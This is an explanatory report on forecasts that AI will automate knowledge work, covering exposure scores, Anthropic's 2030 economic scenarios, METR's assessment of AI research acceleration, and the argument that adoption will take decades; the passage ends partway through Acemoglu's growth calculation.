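# AI and the automation of knowledge work over the next decade: what experts agree on, what they dispute, and what the evidence shows

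## What a forecast of automated knowledge work claims

Knowledge work is paid work that produces information or decisions, such as programming, law, accounting, analysis and customer support. Forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will automate much of it by the mid-2030s rest mainly on progress in large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to write prose and computer code. Earlier automation affected routine work most, but language models also affect better-paid occupations. Daniel Rock, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Knowledge at Wharton that they are much more likely to affect lawyers, analysts, scientists and technologists, and have little to do with the work of cooks and carpenters.

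At the end of 2026, AI systems already do a good deal of knowledge work under human direction. They write and repair software, search the web, draft documents and carry out tasks of several steps in office programs. Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. AI systems still get details wrong. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) gave almost 5,000 simulated office requests to Kimi-k2.5, an openly available model that its maker has since superseded. It mostly followed the right sequence of steps but carried out only about 60% of the required software operations correctly.

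A task is one piece of work with its own result, and a job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do. Software that reads medical scans takes over one of a radiologist's tasks and leaves the rest of the job. AI automates a task when it does the task in place of a person, and augments a person when it helps them do the task faster or better. The same system can do either. When Somerstep and colleagues let a simulated user steer an AI model, the model completed more of each workflow than it did alone, but made more errors in the individual operations. Augmentation may still eliminate jobs, since an office may need fewer accountants if each one handles twice as many accounts.

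### Four steps from capability to job loss

A forecast of job loss joins four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. **Capability:** AI can do the task in a test.
2. **Performance at work:** AI does the task reliably and cheaply under ordinary working conditions.
3. **Adoption:** employers use AI for the task and reorganise work around it. Economists call this spread into actual use diffusion.
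4. **Employment:** fewer people then have jobs.

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of how well AI models fix software, uses reported bugs, such as an online shop's checkout adding sales tax twice. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model receives the bug report and the unrepaired program, then writes a fix. The examiners then run automatic checks to see whether the ones that failed before the fix now pass and the ones that passed before still do.

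A high score supports the claim of capability, with caveats. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as a reason for dropping the test, meaning that models had learned from test material, which inflates scores. OpenAI also points out that checks can be too strict, rejecting correct fixes because their writers designed them to confirm one particular fix.

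Even if the model's correction passes the checks, the shop's senior programmer may send it back because it is hard to maintain or breaks something the checks don't cover. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which measures AI by the length of task it completes half the time, reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Reviewing the correction also takes time. If the programmer needs thirty minutes to check a repair that would have taken forty minutes to make, the shop saves ten minutes of work but has to pay to run the model.

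Even if the correction is good and cheap, the shop may refuse to give an outside system access to its payment code, or may never change who approves what. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, compared a US government list of work tasks with usage records for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Only 7.6% of the tasks they could match had enough recorded use to count. The true share is at least that high, because the records omit every rival model and most specialised products. Somerstep and colleagues also found that use lagged behind capability in nine occupations, but they compared a 2026 model with conversations from older versions of ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from the age of the data.

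Finally, suppose the shop adopts the system and each repair takes half the time. The owner can employ fewer programmers, or keep them all and order improvements that used to cost too much. American figures from autumn 2026 are mixed. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 15% rise in software job listings alongside a 20% fall in young developers' employment. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *AI tooling replaces entry-level coders*, describe AI taking on junior coding work while smaller businesses hire. The computer scientist Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, points out that software developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI.

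The forecast is right only if all four claims are true, so their probabilities multiply. A forecaster might give a 90% chance that AI becomes capable of the work, an 80% chance that a capable system performs well on the job, a 70% chance that employers then adopt it, and a 50% chance that adoption reduces employment. The chance of all four is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 25%, even though each step is at least as likely as not. This calculation simplifies real cases, in which each step is a matter of degree and timing, a cheaper system is adopted faster, and employers can cut hiring just because they expect AI to do the work soon.

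### How researchers score exposure

Headlines about the share of jobs that AI will "affect" usually draw on exposure scores, which estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could speed up substantially. The dominant set comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, which the journal *Science* published in a later version in 2024. They began with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes 1,016 occupations through 19,265 tasks. Raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a piece of work, at a quality where the recipient would not notice or care about the machine's help. They sorted the work into three classes:

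- **E0, no exposure:** the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a chatbot alone can halve the time.
- **E2, exposure with added software:** a chatbot alone cannot halve the time, but software that developers could build on top of it could.

The authors' main measure counts E1 tasks in full and E2 tasks at half weight, because putting the extra software to use takes further investment:

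exposure = share of tasks in E1 + ½ × share of tasks in E2

An occupation with ten equally important tasks, two in E1 and four in E2, therefore scores 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.4. In practice, tasks that O\*NET lists as core to an occupation count double. The ratings came from the authors, from contractors experienced in reviewing language models' output, and from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. On this measure, the human ratings and GPT-4's agreed about 66% of the time.

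Estimates of exposure depend heavily on the weight given to E2, the tasks that a language model could affect only with added software. In the *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs*, about 1.8% of jobs have more than half their tasks affected by a language model with a simple interface. Including current and likely future software raises the figure to just over 46%. Mouchel and colleagues took GPT-4's ratings from 2023 and varied the weight on added software from zero to full. The number of American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 ranged from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, with 36.2 million at the usual weight of one half. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because the choice is about how much credit to give today for software that nobody has built.

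So an exposure score addresses the capability step, and some of the capability it counts is hypothetical. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when employers would adopt the technology, or separate tasks where AI would assist workers from tasks where it would displace them. They acknowledged that their raters knew language models better than they knew most of the occupations, and that good labels would need people who do the work or know it in depth. They also wrote that the analysis would largely fail if jobs do not break down into lists of tasks.

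The scores also count tasks without accounting for how long each one takes, which matters because employers pay for hours. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated how long workers spend on each O\*NET task. Massage therapists looked highly exposed, with 44% of their tasks affected, but those tasks, such as keeping treatment records, fill only about 16% of their working time. For actuaries, the affected tasks made up 37% of all tasks but 89% of working time. Weighting by time changed 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, mostly replacing clerical and customer service jobs with analytical ones. The time estimates rest partly on a language model's ranking of which tasks take longer, though that ranking agreed fairly well with rankings by small groups of workers in five occupations.

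The ratings are also hard to inspect. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) objects that they do not show how the rater arrived at a score, although the judgement is complex. When taking a customer's order, for example, a language model may manage some steps, such as adding up the prices, but not others. The ratings go out of date too. Economists were still using the 2023 scores in 2026, by which time Mouchel and colleagues had built a new index with newer models, workplace information and Claude usage data. Their index raised the score for market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89 and lowered the score for court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21.

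A low exposure score doesn't mean an occupation is safe either. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) finds that some occupations with low scores on the older measure are well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system improves by trial and reward. Exposure is best used as a guide to where AI might matter. Reading "46% of jobs" as a forecast of unemployment leaves out three of the four steps.

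### Unconditional and conditional forecasts

An unconditional forecast is what someone expects after weighing every way that AI might develop. A conditional forecast is what the same person expects if a stated scenario comes true. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists for both. The US labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The economists' median forecast for 2050 was 58.3%. It was 55.0% when they were asked to assume a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

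These answers do not conflict, because the economists on average gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance. If a forecaster also gives it a 14% chance, and expects participation of 55% in that scenario and 59% otherwise, their overall forecast is 0.14 × 55 + 0.86 × 59, or about 58.4%. If a report quoted the 55% from this forecaster and the 58.4% from a colleague with identical beliefs, the two would appear to disagree by more than three percentage points.

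This mistake is easy to make with public statements because they often leave out the condition or the probability. Chicago Booth Review reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. "Could" doesn't specify a probability, so his remark does not contradict an economist's median forecast, though the two may disagree about other things.

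An unconditional forecast also assumes a world with AI. Even the survey's "slow" scenario has AI handling, by 2030, half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Karger and colleagues told respondents to count a capability as achieved only if AI could match people's present cost and reliability, but warned them that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties might still delay its use. Their conditional forecasts therefore assume capability and much of what performance at work requires, leaving the forecaster to judge adoption and employment.

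### Who the practitioners are

Three groups each have direct knowledge of part of this chain: people who build AI, people whose work it may automate, and the economists and forecasters who study its effects.

People who build AI models know the most about what the models can do, because they see them before the public does and can tell which weaknesses further training is reducing. They know much less about the daily work of, for example, an insurance clerk, and their employers profit when customers and investors expect a great deal of AI.

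People who do a job can say which of its tasks appear in no job description, which errors are harmless and which would lose a client, so their evidence is most relevant to performance at work. But they usually see only their own workplace and the tools their employer has bought, and their livelihoods are at stake.

Economists study how earlier technologies spread and what happened to employment afterwards, so they are best placed to forecast adoption and employment. The forecasters include "superforecasters", people with a record of exceptional accuracy, most of whom came from the top 2% of entrants in a US government forecasting tournament. They are skilled at putting probabilities on uncertain events, but like the economists, they rely largely on others for information about the state of the technology. Karger and colleagues' final expert sample had 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals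 and 25 AI policy professionals. The survey also included separate groups of superforecasters and the general public, but no group of lawyers, accountants or support agents recruited for their knowledge of their own work.

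## The case that AI will soon replace much knowledge work

The best-known forecast of rapid job loss comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In May 2025, he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push overall unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Fortune, 2026).

Amodei went further in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that would displace people from less skilled work first and more skilled work later, and might leave a lasting class of people with no job or very low pay. By May 2026 he had softened his position, describing automation as multiplying what workers produce. He cited the Jevons paradox, in which total use of something rises when it becomes cheaper. By that logic, cheaper code could mean more work for programmers.

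A second group gives dates for what AI will be able to do. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to far surpassing people at every kind of mental work during 2027. Most of them expected slower progress. One co-author wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year but had a median of 2028, and that others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests treating the scenario as faster than roughly 80% of possible outcomes.

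Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who also leads Anthropic's studies of the economics of transformative AI, argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that progress towards AI as capable as people would diminish the role of labour and raise productivity enormously. His argument sets no date for this. *The Economics of Transformative AI* compares the change with the Industrial Revolution. Before then, land was scarce and the population could grow, so extra output went into feeding more people and wages stayed low. Industry then made machines easy to multiply, so workers became the scarce input and their pay rose. AI that could do people's work would make labour easy to multiply too, since a company could run another copy on more chips, and labour would lose the scarcity that keeps wages up.

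### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Anthropic quantified three possible scenarios for the American economy in *What will our economic future look like?* and the technical paper behind it, Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they are not predictions.

Their model treats the economy as a very large number of pieces of work, such as one review of one contract. They assume values for how much work AI can do by 2030, how much of that work people use it for, how much each use raises productivity, and how often AI works alone. The model then calculates output, wages and unemployment. "Knowledge work" here covers management, professional, sales and office occupations, which include teachers and many health workers and make up about 62% of American employment.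 The first two rows below show the paper's inputs converted from shares of all work to shares of knowledge work.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work AI can do | 32% | 48% | 80% |
| Knowledge work people use AI for | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Share of that use in which AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
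| Knowledge workers' wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment. In the extreme one, nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed. Since knowledge workers make up 62% of all workers, that is about 11% or 12% of the total. So within this model, unemployment reaches the low end of Amodei's forecast only in something like the extreme scenario.

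The extreme scenario also requires very fast adoption. Korinek and colleagues' starting values imply that people were using AI for only about 2% of knowledge work in mid-2026. To reach 48% by 2030, that share would have to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years. The starting estimate may be too low, because it relies on data from late 2025 and gives half weight to cases where AI only assists. If so, the increase would be smaller.

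Employment figures cannot yet show which path the economy is on, because the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek and colleagues write that the muted effects so far fit either a modest future or the beginning of an extreme one. Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could settle the question, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

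The economists who reviewed the paper before publication disagreed about its scenarios. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and some questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. Members of the public were just as divided when Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The median answers implied an outcome close to the substantial scenario, and about a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme one.

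### Why AI might take the new jobs too

People who expect rapid replacement point to how quickly AI is improving. The length of the software tasks that AI models can complete has grown exponentially, and exponential growth can look unimpressive until shortly before its effects become large. If that length doubled every six months, it would grow from one hour to 64 hours in three years, enough for a small project.

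People who make this case expect AI to replace software work first because a computer can check much of it. An AI developer can train a model on millions of programming attempts and reward the ones that pass, without paying anyone to read them. Speed is especially easy to check. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of AI training code run faster, and Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A marketing plan has no such test, so an expert has to read it and may not know for months whether it worked.

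If AI improved only at work that is easy to check, the forecast would apply only to programming and similar work. Anthropic reports that Claude has also improved at vaguer tasks, succeeding at 76% of the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, these are still coding tasks, and Anthropic published the unaudited figures days after filing to go public.

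The next premise, which concerns whether people will have other work to move into, separates this forecast from ordinary predictions about automation. Earlier machines took over some tasks, and people moved into the work that remained or into new work that the machines created. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that the United States gained roughly as many new tasks for people as it lost to automation from 1947 to 1987, but only about half as many from 1987 to 2017. The modest scenario assumes the more recent ratio of one half, while the extreme scenario assumes no new tasks for people.

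A ratio of zero makes sense only if AI can also do the new tasks that automation creates. Suppose a company lets AI write its software and creates a job checking the AI's work. If AI can also do the checking, the new job disappears almost immediately. The historical figures don't support a ratio of zero, so the assumption depends on AI differing from earlier machines by being able to learn new work as readily as people can.

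The argument covers only work done at a computer. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, so wages outside knowledge work rise by a third in their extreme scenario. A richer economy needs more buildings, and people still have to build them. But accountants do not easily become electricians. In American data from 2010 to 2019, only 10% of unemployed managers and professionals who found work took a job outside the knowledge occupations, compared with 28% of sales and office workers. Korinek and colleagues expect that switching would be even harder if millions of people were searching at once.

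### METR's look inside Anthropic

Anthropic writes that the extreme scenario would probably require "recursively self-improving" AI, meaning systems that help build better systems, which then do the same. AI research is mostly programming and analysis, so it could itself be automated. If AI speeds up that research, it could become able to do every other kind of knowledge work sooner.

The best outside evidence on this comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, headcount, AI use and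 the amount of computation used to train models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, to measure how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. It estimates that their scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects uncertainty within one method of analysis, and when METR varied the method, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

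Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

When unreleased internal models are included, AI progress no longer fits a single jump, at the model called Mythos, with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit that pattern.

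METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in progress. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

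Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

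Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. The doubling deserves more weight than the 80%, because METR published a measurement of the doubling but only its judgement on the 80%. Yet the feedback argument depends on the 80%, or something like it, because if new hires or a lucky run of ideas had produced the doubling, better AI would not make the next doubling any easier.

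### How the loop would work

Automated AI research would feed on itself in four steps:

1. An AI model writes code, runs experiments and analyses results for the company that built it.
2. The company's researchers get through more ideas and find more improvements to their algorithms.
3. Those improvements produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation.
4. The new model takes over a larger share of the research, and the cycle starts again.

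In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to infer how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The calculation treats capability as depending on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. METR found no extra growth in compute, so better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, their contribution has to triple for the total to double: from ½ + ½ = 1 to 1½ + ½ = 2. If they used to supply two thirds, their contribution has to grow to two and a half times its previous size. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's figures, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

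Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a standard economic formula:

rate of discovery = √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work. A tenfold gain would mean that every researcher does ten days of work per day. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold in their own work.

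Faster coding alone would struggle to produce a gain that large. In a note of July 2026, METR (2026) gives a formula for converting a speed-up in coding into a speed-up in research as a whole:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the gain in a researcher's total output, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and g is the speed-up in coding. σ measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as deciding what to test. Suppose a researcher spent half the time coding and σ is one half, which means code is a poor replacement for other work. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, total output rises to about 2.2 times its original level. Even if coding became instantaneous, output would only quadruple.

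With those illustrative values, a tenfold gain is possible only if AI also speeds up the thinking, planning and interpreting. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI cannot yet contribute much by itself to the most important parts of training. People may be setting the direction while AI does nearly all the work between their decisions, or AI's share of the acceleration may be smaller than METR guesses.

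Anthropic's past claims of this kind give some reason for caution. In spring 2026, the company suggested that its AI had made staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI was helping them as much as a fourfold speed-up of all their work would. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code, but added that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

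### What could slow it down

Computing power is the most obvious limit. In Cotra's formula, extra labour can compensate for a shortage of chips, but a hundred times the labour gives only ten times the discoveries. If labour and chips substitute less easily than that, a company with a million AI researchers would have most of them waiting for computing time. Kokotajlo's group has replied that better researchers waste fewer experiments, so the same chips would yield more discoveries.

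Experiments also take time. Suppose an idea needs ten days of a researcher's work and then twenty days of training to test it. Making the researcher ten times as fast cuts the total from thirty days to twenty-one, which is only 1.4 times as fast. Running several experiments at once helps, but it requires more chips and isn't possible when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

Weak judgement makes both problems worse. AI researchers call the ability to guess which experiments are worth running "taste". A system that codes very well but has poor taste will waste scarce computing time on bad ideas, or need people to choose its experiments. Taste is harder to train than coding skill, because often the only sure way to test a research idea is to run the expensive experiment.

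Whether the loop speeds up or fades then depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose a new model makes research 20% more productive. The next improvement of the same size will take less time than the last if it requires 10% more work, but more time if it requires 30% more. In the second case, progress slows even though AI is doing the research.

Korinek and colleagues use a pessimistic figure for the economy as a whole, which implies that once the level of technology has doubled, sustaining the same growth rate takes eight to nine times as much research. They also assume that physical work, such as laboratory experiments, limits the pace of research. As a result, AI's help with discovery adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario.

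That result does not count against a loop within AI research, where most experiments run on computers. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out important feedback between research and automation, and call their estimate a likely lower bound. More than one of their reviewers thought the estimate was too low. The result does mean that Anthropic's page and its technical paper treat self-improvement differently. The page says the extreme scenario would probably require it, while the paper assumes the rapid capability gains that self-improvement would have to produce.

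Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore know METR's conclusion on the question that matters most for the loop, but very little about how METR reached it.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

Kokotajlo and several co-authors now publish regular forecasts as the AI Futures Project. One milestone they forecast is the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the dates had become only slightly earlier.

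METR's report changed these forecasts much more. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before the report, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

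They reached these dates by several methods. If AI's research judgement keeps improving at its recent rate, the superhuman researcher would arrive before the end of 2027. Extending the trend in Anthropic's chart of how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending the trend in gains reported by staff gives mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because these methods rely heavily on information from one company.

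The forecasters' most detailed method gives the earliest date. They first combined METR's two main numbers. If progress is about 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. They then kept only the runs of their existing simulation of AI progress that matched this figure. In the median run, the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match a slower pace in May 2026.

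Before METR's report, however, even the most aggressive version of the simulation gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026. A surprise that big is a reason to doubt the simulation as well as to shorten the forecast. Filtering also keeps only the runs that were already unusually fast. Lifland and colleagues say that they wanted to publish quickly, that the modelling may contain errors, and that they reached no strong conclusion about why the simulation had been wrong.

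Their record against *AI 2027* is also mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. By November they thought that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The pace estimate covers many kinds of prediction, while the November one depends on METR's estimate alone.

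### Adoption remains a separate step

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expects AI to become extremely good but to "make its way into the economy more slowly", according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, people use AI for only 60% of the work it can do.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, responds to forecasts of rapid replacement mainly by arguing that faster research inside an AI company does not remove the bottlenecks outside it. An insurer, for example, would still have to test a new system, reorganise its work and satisfy its regulator before it could do without its claims staff. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself.

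## The case that the change will take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving, perhaps quickly, but think the economy will take decades to absorb it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view, because their forecast does not depend on capability reaching a limit. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, comparing it with electricity and the internet. They place their own expectations for its effect on work towards the aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject. They have since written a joint essay with members of the *AI 2027* team, but the two groups still differ greatly on timing.

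### Why faster invention may not mean faster change

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates three processes. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and wide use may require firms to reorganise and social norms and laws to change.

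Suppose an AI company spends a year developing a model that reviews contracts well. A legal software firm needs another year to build a product that can search a law firm's files without mixing up its clients. The law firm spends two years testing the product and teaching its lawyers when to distrust it. The firm then takes five years to change how it trains junior lawyers, who signs off on reviews, and what it charges for work that used to fill ten billable hours. The whole process takes nine years, and it would still take just over eight if the AI company worked ten times as fast.

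In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure: benchmarks for models, experiments with professionals for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for the reorganisation that follows.

Slow adoption can also delay improvements in AI itself, because some systems have to learn from real-world use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because each round of practice put people at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think much office work has a milder form of the same problem. A firm's staff may know which clients want a phone call before they get bad news, but nobody has written it down. An AI system would have to learn this at that firm, and privacy rules might stop the system's developer from using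 the lesson elsewhere.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the slowest change where mistakes are most serious. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, for example by predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis prediction tool made by the health software company Epic shows why caution can be sensible. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed.

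### The gap between capability and reliability

An employer who wants to let AI do a task unsupervised needs to know how often it succeeds and whether it can be relied on to succeed this time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks to see how much this reliability had improved. They measured whether a model gets the same result when it repeats a task, copes with a reworded request or a software fault, can predict when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids serious harm when it fails.

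They score the consistency of results like this:

consistency = average across tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The consistency score for a task is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Imagine two models that each get 80% of insurance claims right. The first always gets the same 80% right and the same 20% wrong, so its consistency is 1. The second has an 80% chance of getting each claim right, so its consistency is 0.36. Once the insurer has learned which claims the first model can handle, it can stop checking those, but it has to check everything the second model does.

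Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. Models from all the leading developers had similar scores. The result supports the view that capability alone will not let employers remove people from the process, but the evidence is limited. Narayanan also co-wrote this paper, its two benchmarks cover only a small part of office work, and it appeared in February 2026, so it does not include models released later that year.

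The formula may also understate progress. A model that goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time has become more useful, but its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Some of the apparent lag could therefore come from models starting to succeed at tasks they used to fail every time.

### The electric factory

The best-known precedent for slow change is the electrification of factories. Devine (1983) found that steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power for American factory machinery around 1900. By 1929 electric motors supplied about 78%, 45 years after a factory first used one.

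In steam-powered factories, a central engine drove the machines, so owners placed some of them close to the engine even when that made no sense for the product. According to History News Network, the first owners to switch to electricity began by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor, and productivity barely improved. The gains came after they rebuilt factories on one floor, arranged the machines in the order of production, and gave each worker a small motor to start and stop at will. Workers who made more decisions needed more training and different contracts.

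The economic historian Paul David, whose account Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, found that nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear gain in the productivity statistics. Computers followed a similar pattern. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, the economist Robert Solow observed that computers were in wide use in the 1980s but their effect did not show up in the productivity figures.

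An insurer that gives every claims handler a chatbot but keeps the same forms and chain of approvals is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. If AI followed the electric motor's timetable, starting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, most work would still be done the old way in 2038.

Some of the delay, however, came from obstacles that AI does not face. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found large gains for factories that electrified and cites finance and infrastructure as reasons many others did not electrify. A law office that already has computers can start using AI without a new power line or building.

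Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, suggests that AI may also differ from earlier technologies by becoming able to adapt itself to a job, whereas employers had to reorganise jobs around the earlier ones. People had to work out better factory layouts for electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI system might read the insurer's old forms, learn its approval rules and propose simpler ones. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, adds that a slow start does not show that a technology will stay slow. The precedent is strongest if people still have to redesign the work and persuade colleagues to accept the changes.

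### Acemoglu's growth calculation

Daron Acemoglu turned the case for slow change into a number. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates how much AI would add to total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, over ten years. The calculation multiplies four numbers:

exposed share of work × share of that worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

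Acemoglu estimated that about 20% of work, weighted by wages, is exposed to AI, using exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues. Based on a study of computer vision, he assumed that automation would be cheaper than paying people for 23% of that exposed work. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of work that AI would affect within ten years. He put the labour savings on that work at 27%, the average gain in two experiments, one with customer service agents and one with professional writers. Labour made up a little over half of the cost of the affected work, so a 27% saving on labour would cut its total cost by about 14.4%.

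0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

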